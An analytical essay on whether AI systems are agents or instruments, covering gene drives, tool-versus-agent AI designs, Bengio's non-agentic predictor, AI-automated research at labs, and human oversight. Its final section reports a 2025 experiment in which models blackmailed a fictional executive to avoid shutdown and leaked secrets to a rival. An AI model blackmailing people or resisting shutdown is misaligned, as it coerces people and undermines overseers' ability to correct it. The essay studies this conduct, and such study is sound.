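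Five features might separate agents from instruments: acting without a command, spreading beyond the owner's control, adapting actions to reach a goal, having goals the owner did not set, and being answerable for one's actions. Each has problems when applied to things other than AI.

### Acting without a command

A thing acts without a command if it does something that nobody told it to do at that moment. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats this as the minimal form of autonomy. A television does nothing until someone switches it on, and ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, but an animal starts acting by itself.

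Many obvious instruments also pass this test. In *Computer systems* (2006), the ethicist Deborah Johnson described a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. The mine explodes without anyone's command, and the soldiers who buried it may have forgotten where it is, but it still does only what its designers built it to do.

Whether a system passes can also depend on things outside it. If a programmer sets a timer to prompt a chatbot every minute, the chatbot will appear to start work on its own, though the model has not changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one model can be a very different kind of agent depending on its tools and surroundings. They grade autonomy from 0, for a system that can act only as its user dictates, to 5, for one that needs no oversight. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools gets a 3. Waymo's self-driving car gets a 4,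 the highest grade among their four examples, though nobody thinks it has its own reasons for making a trip.

A more useful question is how much a system decides between commands. A chatbot may decide only the wording of a few paragraphs. An AI agent may receive one instruction and then work for days, taking thousands of steps and choosing which files to read, which programs to run and when to stop. Such a system is hard to supervise, because a person who wanted to approve every step would also have to spend days on the job. Even so, it may be working faithfully on its owner's task the whole time.

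### Spreading beyond the owner's control

A thing is beyond its owner's control if it keeps having effects after the owner tries to stop it. The clearest example is the gene drive, a piece of DNA used in biotechnology. It cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Nearly all of a parent's offspring then inherit the drive, whereas each would have only an even chance of inheriting an ordinary gene.

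If the copying never fails, the drive does its carriers no harm and the insects mate at random, the share of chromosomes without the drive squares in every generation:

$$w_n = w_0^{2^n}$$

where *w₀* is the share without it at the start and *wₙ* the share after *n* generations. If 1% of chromosomes carry the drive at first, *w₀* is 0.99, and after nine generations only about 0.6% are still without it. Mosquitoes can get through nine generations in less than a year.

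Real drives are less reliable, because some cells repair the cut in a way that stops the drive from cutting there again. But in 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive designed to make female malaria mosquitoes sterile had spread to every insect in their cages within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations then died out.

A gene drive designed to make mosquitoes less fertile doesn't plan its spread. It would copy itself in the same way if it made them more fertile. A chess program, by contrast, selects moves that lead towards checkmate, changes course when its opponent does something unexpected, and can beat any human player. But it remains under human control, because someone can stop it by closing a window on the screen.

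Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measure of "efficacy" helps explain the difference. It combines how much a system can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are a simulation, a setting where people have to carry out the system's suggestions, or the physical world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, scores 1 out of 5 because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Waymo's car scores 4. Skill at reaching a goal is therefore separate from power over the world. A gene drive, for example, has a great deal of power but no skill.

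### Adapting actions to reach a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical way to decide whether something has goals. One can predict what a thing will do from physics, from its design, or by assuming that it wants something and will act sensibly to get it. Dennett called the last method the "intentional stance". On Dung's reading, a system has goals if assuming that it has them helps people predict, understand or control it. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can safely predict that it will try to take an undefended queen. Assuming that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing to what we can already predict from its design.

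If we judge a thing only by what it does, we can mistake an accident for a purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe just as something trying to stop the water would. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay where it was if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

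Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way in the rest. If it tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that it slips the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that goes right whatever happens has a habit, and its choice of direction isn't aimed at the cheese.

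A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

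This is a sensible point about thermostats, but it makes the definition depend on where one draws a system's boundaries. Natural selection would have produced different mosquitoes if biting people had not provided food for their eggs. By the same reasoning, the mosquito species together with its evolutionary history would pass the test, although evolution isn't trying to do anything.

AI raises the same problem because developers usually stop changing a model's internal settings before they release it. Kenton and colleagues concluded that, for systems that learn by trial and reward, the training process is an agent but the finished system generally isn't, because it can no longer adapt. Language models have weakened that conclusion. If a language model reads that a command which used to save files now deletes them, it can stop using the command, even though its internal settings are fixed.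 Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because you can tell them what has changed. The same is now true of many AI systems.

Harari described AI as learning and changing by itself, which is different from adapting during a task. A chatbot can use what a person told it ten minutes ago, and some keep notes from earlier conversations, but most of the large changes between versions come from the company that trains it.

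Dung also distinguishes goals from habits, using a stricter standard than the intentional stance. Psychologists call control goal-directed when a system chooses actions by representing both what they will lead to and how valuable each outcome is. In habitual control, the system has only learned that certain actions tend to work in certain situations. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and that food later makes it ill, stopping suggests a goal, while continuing suggests a habit. Programs can also use either kind of control, and someone who only watches a program succeed may not be able to tell which.

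### Having goals the owner did not give

This feature matters most to Harari's claim, because a knife that chooses murder must have a goal of its own. But "a goal the owner did not give" can mean several things. An AI agent that someone asks to repair a website may decide to copy the customer database before starting, in case the repair goes wrong. Nobody told it to make the copy, but the copy serves the task. Making the copy is a subgoal, and any system that plans will have many subgoals.

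Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the complexity of goals from 0 to 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and Waymo's car both get 4, for breaking a complex goal into many subgoals and balancing them. None of their four examples gets 5, which is for systems that can also generate goals of their own without limit. The examples are old by AI standards, and current systems can work on much longer tasks. But longer tasks mostly have more subgoals, which aren't evidence of a new final goal.

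Training can produce a final goal that nobody intended. Suppose a trainer rewards a mouse for reaching cheese that is always on the right. The mouse might learn to look for cheese, or it might learn to go to the right-hand square. Both would earn the same reward, so the trainer would have to move the cheese to find out which goal the mouse had learned. Researchers have seen the equivalent in a video game, where a program trained with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level kept running there after they moved the coin.

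Dung counts a system as highly autonomous only if it can develop goals that its designer did not deliberately give it, as a cat acquires new preferences during its life. The program in the video game arguably developed such a goal, but only by mistake, and it couldn't consider whether reaching the end of the level was worth doing. Dung's most demanding dimension of agency, intentionality, includes the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them. His examples are humans and perhaps some intelligent animals. He assumes that this ability doesn't require consciousness but acknowledges that other philosophers disagree.

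An AI system's goals all come from its designers or its training, but that alone doesn't rule out their being its own, since people don't choose their first goals either. Evolution gives them hunger, and parents and teachers give them much of the rest. A soldier whose loyalty comes entirely from his upbringing can still be loyal, and can act on that loyalty against his government's wishes.

A more useful test is what a system does when its goal and its owner's wishes conflict. When both call for the same action, nobody can tell from outside whether the system has a goal of its own. If it persists against its owner's wishes in many different situations, a goal becomes a better explanation than a mistake. A single harmful action isn't enough evidence, because the system may have misunderstood an instruction.

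### Being answerable

A thing is answerable if others can reasonably demand its reasons, blame it for what it did and expect it to put things right. Johnson denies that computers can be answerable on their own. She takes from philosophy five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action open to moral judgement:

- Someone has mental states that give a reason for acting, including an intention to act.
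- Something happens outwardly, such as a movement of the body.
- The mental states cause the outward event.
- The event has an effect on the world.
- The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson thinks computers can easily meet the last four conditions, if their internal workings can take the place of mental states as the cause. In her view, they fail the first because they have no mental states and, even if they did, could not freely form an intention. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Johnson attributes the difference to John's freely formed intention to act.

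She calls computers "moral entities" rather than morally neutral objects, because designers build purposes into them and users employ them for those purposes. She holds that the designer, the machine and the user act together. A machine can also influence its user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a search engine, which affects what people see by ranking the results.

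Johnson holds the designer and user responsible even for a program that breaks into computers, plants a worm in them and gets better with practice. They may not know exactly how it works, but they took the risk of releasing it, and it learns only as someone programmed it to learn. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) considers a harder case, a program that rewrites itself so thoroughly that its original designer might no longer be responsible. Johnson's reasoning implies that the designer still would be.

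Her argument is strong on the responsibility of designers and users, but weaker on what machines could become. She admits that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious" and that we can't know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it in the way that matters. This is a reason to be unsure whether computers could be moral agents, but she concludes that they never can be. The fact that people made the machine doesn't settle the question either, because people also make children, and parents eventually stop being responsible for what their children do.

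*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) takes almost the opposite approach and counts something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent can do good or evil without having a mind, free will or responsibility. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features the observer has chosen to look at. For example, a user may see a program change its own rules, while a programmer who reads the code sees one fixed procedure for updating some numbers.

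Floridi still holds a similar view. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* describes a lecture in which he argues that AI is a new kind of agency that gets things done without understanding or intention. Johnson replied to the 2004 paper that a level of abstraction is no use for questions of moral agency if it leaves out the people who design and use the machine. Neither side holds the software itself responsible, but they disagree about whether it helps to call a program's behaviour good or evil without considering those people.

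Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency is a status that arises from social interaction and can vary with the observer, rather than something found inside an individual. They warn that persuading the public that AI is "agentic" could shift blame from companies to their models. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company says its model "decided" something, though it doesn't show that the description is false.

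Being answerable is a poor test of agency. A two-year-old pursues goals but is not answerable for its actions. Rivers have no goals, yet some legal systems recognise them as persons with rights, as Harari mentioned at Davos.

### Eight cases compared

The table applies the five tests to examples from all three technologies, with a corporation for comparison.

| | Acts without a command? | Spreads beyond control? | Adapts to reach a goal? | Has goals its owner did not give? | Answerable? |
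|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, at a set temperature | No | No, unless its designers count as part of it | No | No |
| Modified seed | Yes, it grows | Sometimes, through pollen or spilled seed | Only as other plants do | Only growth and survival | No |
| Gene-drive mosquito | Yes | Yes, by inheritance | The insect does, the drive doesn't | The insect's own, such as finding blood | No |
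| Drug-carrying nanoparticle | Yes, once in the body | No, it can't copy itself | No | No | No |
| Chess program | No, it waits for a game | No | Yes, within the game | No | No |
| Chatbot | No, it waits for a prompt | Not by itself | Yes, within a conversation | Disputed | No |
| AI agent on a days-long task | Yes, after one instruction | Not normally, though some have broken into outside computers | Yes, over thousands of steps | Subgoals, yes; final goals, disputed | No |
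| Corporation | Yes, through its staff | Sometimes, when managers stop serving the owners | Yes | Sometimes, such as growth for its own sake | Yes, in court |

No single column separates AI from the other technologies. The mosquito does better than a chatbot in several of them, and even has goals that the laboratory never gave it. But it has few goals and can't make long plans to reach them, so people don't fear that it will outwit them. An AI agent can pursue almost any goal that someone can put into words, and can change its methods when they fail. That combination sets it apart from seeds, mosquitoes and nanoparticles, whether one calls it an agent or an instrument.

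The corporation is the only one of the eight that passes every test at least some of the time. Harari points out that although the law treats a company as a person, executives and shareholders make its decisions, whereas he expects that AI will soon be able to run a company with no people involved. He is right that this would be new. Staff can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper, and a corporation without staff would lose those checks. But his example also shows that people already live with powerful agents that aren't human beings, and that a thing can be someone's property and still be an agent.

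### Three questions in one

The dispute over whether AI is an agent or an instrument runs together three questions that need different kinds of evidence:

- *Can it act unsupervised?* Engineers can measure this by giving a system longer tasks and seeing how often it needs help. For AI agents the answer is already yes for many tasks.
- *Does it pursue ends of its own?* This takes evidence from cases in which the system's apparent goal conflicts with what its owner wants.
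- *Who answers for it?* Courts, lawmakers and custom decide this. Facts about the machine are relevant, but they can't settle it alone, any more than the biology of dogs settles who pays when one bites a postman.

Whether something acts unsupervised, whether it has ends of its own, and who is responsible for what it does are separate questions. A landmine acts unsupervised but has no ends of its own, and people are responsible for what it does. A prisoner on a work gang has his own ends but hardly ever acts unsupervised. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of autonomy mostly concern supervision, Harari's knife example concerns ends, and Johnson's argument concerns responsibility. Harari and Johnson disagree less than their slogans suggest. Harari told the Davos audience that AIs have neither a body nor a mind, and Johnson accepted that computers can behave independently once people have deployed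 them.

### How a thing can be both

"Agent" describes how something chooses its actions, while "instrument" describes whose purposes its effects follow from, so one thing can be both. A company's buyer, for example, compares suppliers, haggles and changes plans when a shipment is late, without asking the owner at each step. She is an agent, and when she buys what the company needs, she is also the owner's instrument for getting it. Her ability to make these decisions herself makes her much more useful as an instrument.

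In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, as a lawyer does for a client. This is close to the opposite of what Harari means. Johnson and Powers's *Computers as Surrogate Agents* likens computers to people in such roles. The comparison also explains why owners of AI systems worry. An employee has her own interests and her employer can't always watch her, so she may choose a supplier because he takes her to lunch. Employers use pay, audits and the threat of dismissal to keep her interests close to theirs. AI developers have to rely on training and monitoring, and can't be sure what interests, if any, an AI has.

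A thing can also be neither an agent nor an instrument. If a gene drive spread into a species its makers never meant to alter, its effects there would not follow from anyone's purposes, but it would still have no purpose of its own. Losing control of a technology therefore does not prove that it has become an agent.

Harari's examples fit the idea that AI could be both an agent and an instrument. At Davos he warned that "AI immigrants" would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States. If so, they would be its instruments, however cleverly they acted. He also compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom Vortigern, a fifth-century British ruler, is said to have invited to fight the Picts and Scots, and who then took over the country. The mercenaries were agents all along, but they were also Vortigern's instruments until they began fighting for their own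 ends.

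## Whether AI will be built as a tool or as an agent

If something can be both an agent and an instrument, the makers of an AI system can partly choose how much it does by itself. They can sell a system that gives advice, one that also carries it out, or one that decides which problems to work on. Several researchers have proposed designs that stop at advice or split up the work so that no single system pursues a large goal. Others expect such designs to lose in the market, because customers will pay more for a system that does the whole task.

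### Advice without action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that warned of the dangers of superintelligence. He thought it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. In a passage quoted in *Tools versus agents*, he says that both kinds of program start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool shows the user a summary of the action, its likely effects and the alternatives.

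Karnofsky's example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. The program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked this way, and that a very capable AI could too.

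The safety of this design depends on the person who reads the summary. If a tool were asked to prevent human suffering, it might list killing everyone alongside curing every disease, and anyone would reject the plan to kill everyone. But few people would notice a disastrous side effect in the fortieth step of a plan too long to read, and the summary might leave it out.

A programmer could also easily turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent by replacing the instruction to display the best action with one to execute it. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the tool might recommend this change. If its owner asks for the best plan that uses only the resources they control, those resources include the AI, which may be the most capable thing they own. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act. The owner could refuse, but the recommendation would often be a good one by their standards.

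### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler, the engineer who had proposed molecular manufacturing, offered a different design, "comprehensive AI services", in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Each service would do one kind of task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power, and would stop when it delivered the result. One of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a single all-purpose agent could.

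For a large project, such as a railway, some services would propose plans, and others, trained separately, would look for flaws and estimate costs. People would choose a plan, and further services would carry out parts of it and check each other's work. No single system would have the goal of building the railway.

The weak point in Drexler's proposal is coordination, because customers would rather make one request than manage fifty services, so somebody will sell them a service that manages the others. The more that service plans and decides, the more it resembles the agent that Drexler wanted to do without. He didn't claim that nobody would build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes concerns about agents are important.

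AI companies have since followed only part of his design. They build general models that can translate, program and draft contracts, rather than narrow services. But their agents often divide a long job among copies of the model, each with a limited task.

### A predictor without goals

The most detailed design for a non-agentic AI comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances", the actions open to a system. They argue that an AI would need all three for people to lose control of it in the ways the group fears. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

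It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Here *D* is the data, *X* the question, *Y* a possible answer and *T* a theory. A theory's weight, *P(T | D)*, depends on how well it fits the data and on how simply it can be stated. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so if two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

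Averaging matters when the system checks whether an action is safe. Suppose one theory has a weight of 90% and gives a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a weight of 10% and gives a 30% chance. A system that used only the most likely theory would report 0.1%. The weighted average is about 3.1%, which would block the action if the limit were 1%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might keep an AI system from acquiring goals. When the system reads that AI will never surpass humans, it should record that someone made this claim, not that the claim is true. It would then have to explain what people say instead of learning to imitate their speech and desires. Training must also never reward a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them,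 but training would not reward this predictor for flattery.

People who do want an agent would put the goal-seeking part in separate code that they can inspect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the surrounding code can stop the installation. *AI Safety* also recommends independent checks, so that safety doesn't depend on the predictor alone.

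Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may affect how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence. That would work for an election but not for a popular navigation app, because a road it forecast to be empty would fill up once thousands of drivers followed the forecast.

The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require coordinated wrong answers to many questions, which are rare unless something in training makes them more likely. The proof doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. The paper specifies what sorting claims from facts must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for doing it. As of 2025, the underlying methods had been shown to work only on small, specialised problems.

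Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, and feeding in the results. The design therefore addresses goals that arise by accident during training but can't prevent people from adding goals on purpose. Bengio and colleagues rely on laws, security measures and treaties for that.

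### Control without approving every step

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, don't think people need a new kind of AI to stay in control. They argue that control can fall between a perfectly obedient model and a person who approves every action. Engineers already use many such methods, including limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs. When machines took over heavy physical work, many people moved into operating and supervising them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of work to similarly consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does.

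Stock trading programs buy and sell far too quickly for anyone to approve each order. In August 2012, a faulty software update at the American firm Knight Capital set off millions of unwanted trades and cost the firm about $440 million in 45 minutes. Firms and exchanges limit how much a program may trade and halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but they did not go back to approving every order.

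In automated trading, people still control the totals but no longer control the individual trades. This kind of control suits failures that engineers can anticipate. It is less reassuring for a system that can look for ways around its limits, which a faulty trading program cannot do.

### The argument that agents will win

The best-known case against tool AI is an essay from 2016 by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American writer. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools on price and on intelligence. The argument has five main premises:

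- *People want results.* A traveller wants to be at the destination and has no interest in directions for their own sake.
- *Human approval is slow.* If a person accounts for half the delay in each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the trading speed.
- *Human help loses its value.* In "advanced chess", people and programs play as a team. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because the human had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.
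- *Acting helps a system to learn.* A program that chooses what to try can gather better data than one that studies whatever data it receives.
- *Somebody will choose agents.* People have different attitudes to risk, and in markets and wars the cautious will lose to the rest.

The fourth premise is the most original, and a simple example supports it. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs about a thousand tests if it picks temperatures at random, but only ten if it always picks the temperature halfway between the hottest solid and the coolest liquid so far. Gwern's own example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human players' moves and became better than any human only by playing against itself.

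But a system can choose what to learn from without being free to act in the world. A technician could carry out the ten melting tests, and AlphaGo's moves affected only a board game. Gwern also counts choices inside a computation as a kind of agency, such as which part of an image to examine more closely. These choices make a system more capable without giving it any power to act outside the computation. The premise supports building systems that choose their own data, but not removing people from decisions that affect others.

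Language models also show that a system can learn a great deal without acting, since most of their knowledge comes from predicting text people had already written. Gwern has since concluded from them that tools can be highly intelligent, and that the most intelligent ones are easy to use as agents. GPT-3, an early language model, had learned only to predict text, yet it could imitate agents well.

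Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The proof also leaves out the harm that a system's mistakes do to everyone else, since it covers only how well the system does its task.

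*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, goes further than Gwern. It argues that engineers can't choose to build a docile tool, because training an AI to be more effective also makes it behave more like an agent. Bengio's group accepts much of this argument about current training methods, so it proposes a different kind of training.

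### When it pays to keep a person in the loop

Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says that the pressure to use them will always be there. A simple calculation shows how strong that pressure is. Ignoring everything but money, a company gains by dropping human review of a task when

$$c > p\,q\,L$$

where *c* is the cost of the review, *p* the chance that the reviewer would catch a harmful mistake, *L* the damage the mistake would do, and *q* the share of the damage that the company would have to pay for.

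Suppose having a person review an AI's work costs $20 per task and catches one harmful mistake in every thousand tasks, and each mistake would do $100,000 of damage. If the company has to pay for all the damage, each review saves it $100 on average, so it keeps the reviewer. If it can leave nine-tenths of the damage to other people, each review saves it only $10, so it drops the reviewer. Liability law can therefore determine whether a company keeps human review. But if a better AI makes a tenth as many mistakes, the saving also falls to $10, and the company drops the reviewer even if it is fully liable.

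So liability mostly delays the removal of people while AI becomes more reliable. It is least effective for the largest disasters, because no company can pay out more than it and its insurers have. It also does little to restrain armed forces, which Gwern expects to move towards fully autonomous drones, because they don't compensate the enemy for mistakes.

Reliability is still a serious obstacle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Such a system can save its owner a lot of work if someone checks the results, but few businesses could use it unchecked where failures are expensive. However, reviewers who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking carefully, so human review can lose its value even if the AI doesn't improve.

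Regulators can require companies to keep a person involved whether or not it is profitable. The European Union's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, though it doesn't generally require them to approve each action. The regulation of self-driving cars suggests that regulators may prefer licensing agents to banning them. In 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. Cruise's rival Waymo continued to carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

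### What the companies have built

AI companies now sell agents, as Gwern predicted, and also use them to develop AI. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every one done by the people in its research organisation.

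Over six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, because a researcher may step in simply to change a detail. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

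Anthropic rates AI's part in its work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4, or "leads", for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that at AL4 Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The word "leads" suggests more independence than that. None of the work was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

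According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50. This is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor describe, except that AI companies have also automated most of the supervision. It has little in common with Karnofsky's user reading a summary.

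Waiting for human attention is also slowing the work down, as Gwern expected. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for someone to respond. Without the waiting, the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time. The company would gain less overall, because an employee who runs several agents at once loses little when most of them are idle. But a delay that large still gives managers a strong reason to let agents make more decisions themselves.

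They already do so to some extent. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in its employees' coding sessions with Claude fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It also concluded that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle. If that is right, agents are limited by people's habits and caution as well as by their own abilities, and those habits and that caution may fade as people get used to agents.

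Most of these figures come from companies with products to sell, and outsiders have found some of the evidence weak. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and said that people find such things hard to judge.

METR then studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October, and published its results on 5 November. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use in research. In informal polls, some employees had said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR found that researchers still used the models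 mainly as assistants rather than replacements, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

This is the best outside evidence so far, but readers can't check much of it, because Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show competitors how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, without saying which. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but that development could speed up further.

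OpenAI's experience this summer shows how hard it is to limit work on agents. On 7 August it restricted work on its newest model, Astra, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by 59.2%. Its researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A rule that covers only the most dangerous agent may therefore mostly shift effort to other agents.

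This evidence supports Gwern's view of the trend. Companies have let AI take over more and more of the steps, and fastest where human attention costs them most. But people still choose the goals, and Gwern's argument about speed doesn't show that a company would profit from letting AI choose them instead. A person can set a goal in a minute and leave an agent to work on it for a week, so keeping that decision with people adds almost no delay.

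### The pull in biotechnology and nanotechnology

Biotechnology usually has less to gain from removing the human operator, because experiments and trials take far longer than the decisions between them.

The pull towards automation is stronger where decisions are frequent. People with type 1 diabetes have to judge their insulin doses several times a day. In 2016 American regulators approved a pump that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the supply of insulin every few minutes, though wearers still had to enter their meals. A control program, rather than the insulin itself, has taken over some of the patient's decisions.

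Many other biotechnology products never had an operator. Engineered immune cells, which doctors have used against some blood cancers since 2017, find and kill their targets without further instructions and can multiply in the patient's body. Researchers have therefore worked on ways to control them. In a trial published in 2011, they gave transplant patients immune cells with a self-destruct gene. When the cells began to attack the tissues of some patients, a single dose of a drug killed more than 90% of the cells within half an hour.

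In nanotechnology, chipmakers have removed people from much of the factory floor because skin and clothing shed dust, which ruins chips. Robots now carry the wafers between machines in sealed boxes, while engineers still decide what to make. Molecular manufacturers would have an incentive to build systems that depend on people, for the reasons Phoenix and Drexler gave for preferring nanofactories to free-living replicators. A replicator would be harder to design the fewer kinds of help it could rely on, whereas an AI agent becomes cheaper to run as it needs less human attention.

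## What AI systems have done without being told to

As companies give AI agents more decisions to make, some of those agents have done things that no responsible person asked for or permitted. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026) describes these as cases where a highly capable agent takes a significant action that breaches the limits set by its task or by human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it.

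When an AI system does something it wasn't told to do, it can be seen as an instrument or as an agent. On the instrument reading, people caused the act by setting the objective, misconfiguring a test or removing a safeguard. On the agent reading, the system found an act that nobody had chosen, and sometimes organised it with other systems. Both readings have some support in every case below, because people set the task but nobody asked for the act. They differ over how much of the act the set-up explains.

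### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managed a fictional company's email and had a goal, such as promoting American industry. The model then read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another scenario, models passed secrets to a rival company.

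*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a summary in which Anthropic treated the AI system as an agent. The company attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and ruled out confusion or error. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

When the model faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's, it almost never resorted to blackmail. This suggests that the behaviour depended on what it would achieve, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. Most models also often blackmailed the executive when their replacement would have pursued the same goal, so protecting the assigned goal can't be the whole explanation. The models may have wanted to keep running, or they may have learned from many stories how an AI behaves when someone threatens to switch it off.

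Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic partly agreed. Its researchers had ruled out less harmful options and placed the news of the affair close to the news of the shutdown, which made blackmail the obvious choice. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared such research to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes.

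Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the models had simply been playing along with an obvious fiction, they should have behaved worse when they recognised it. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

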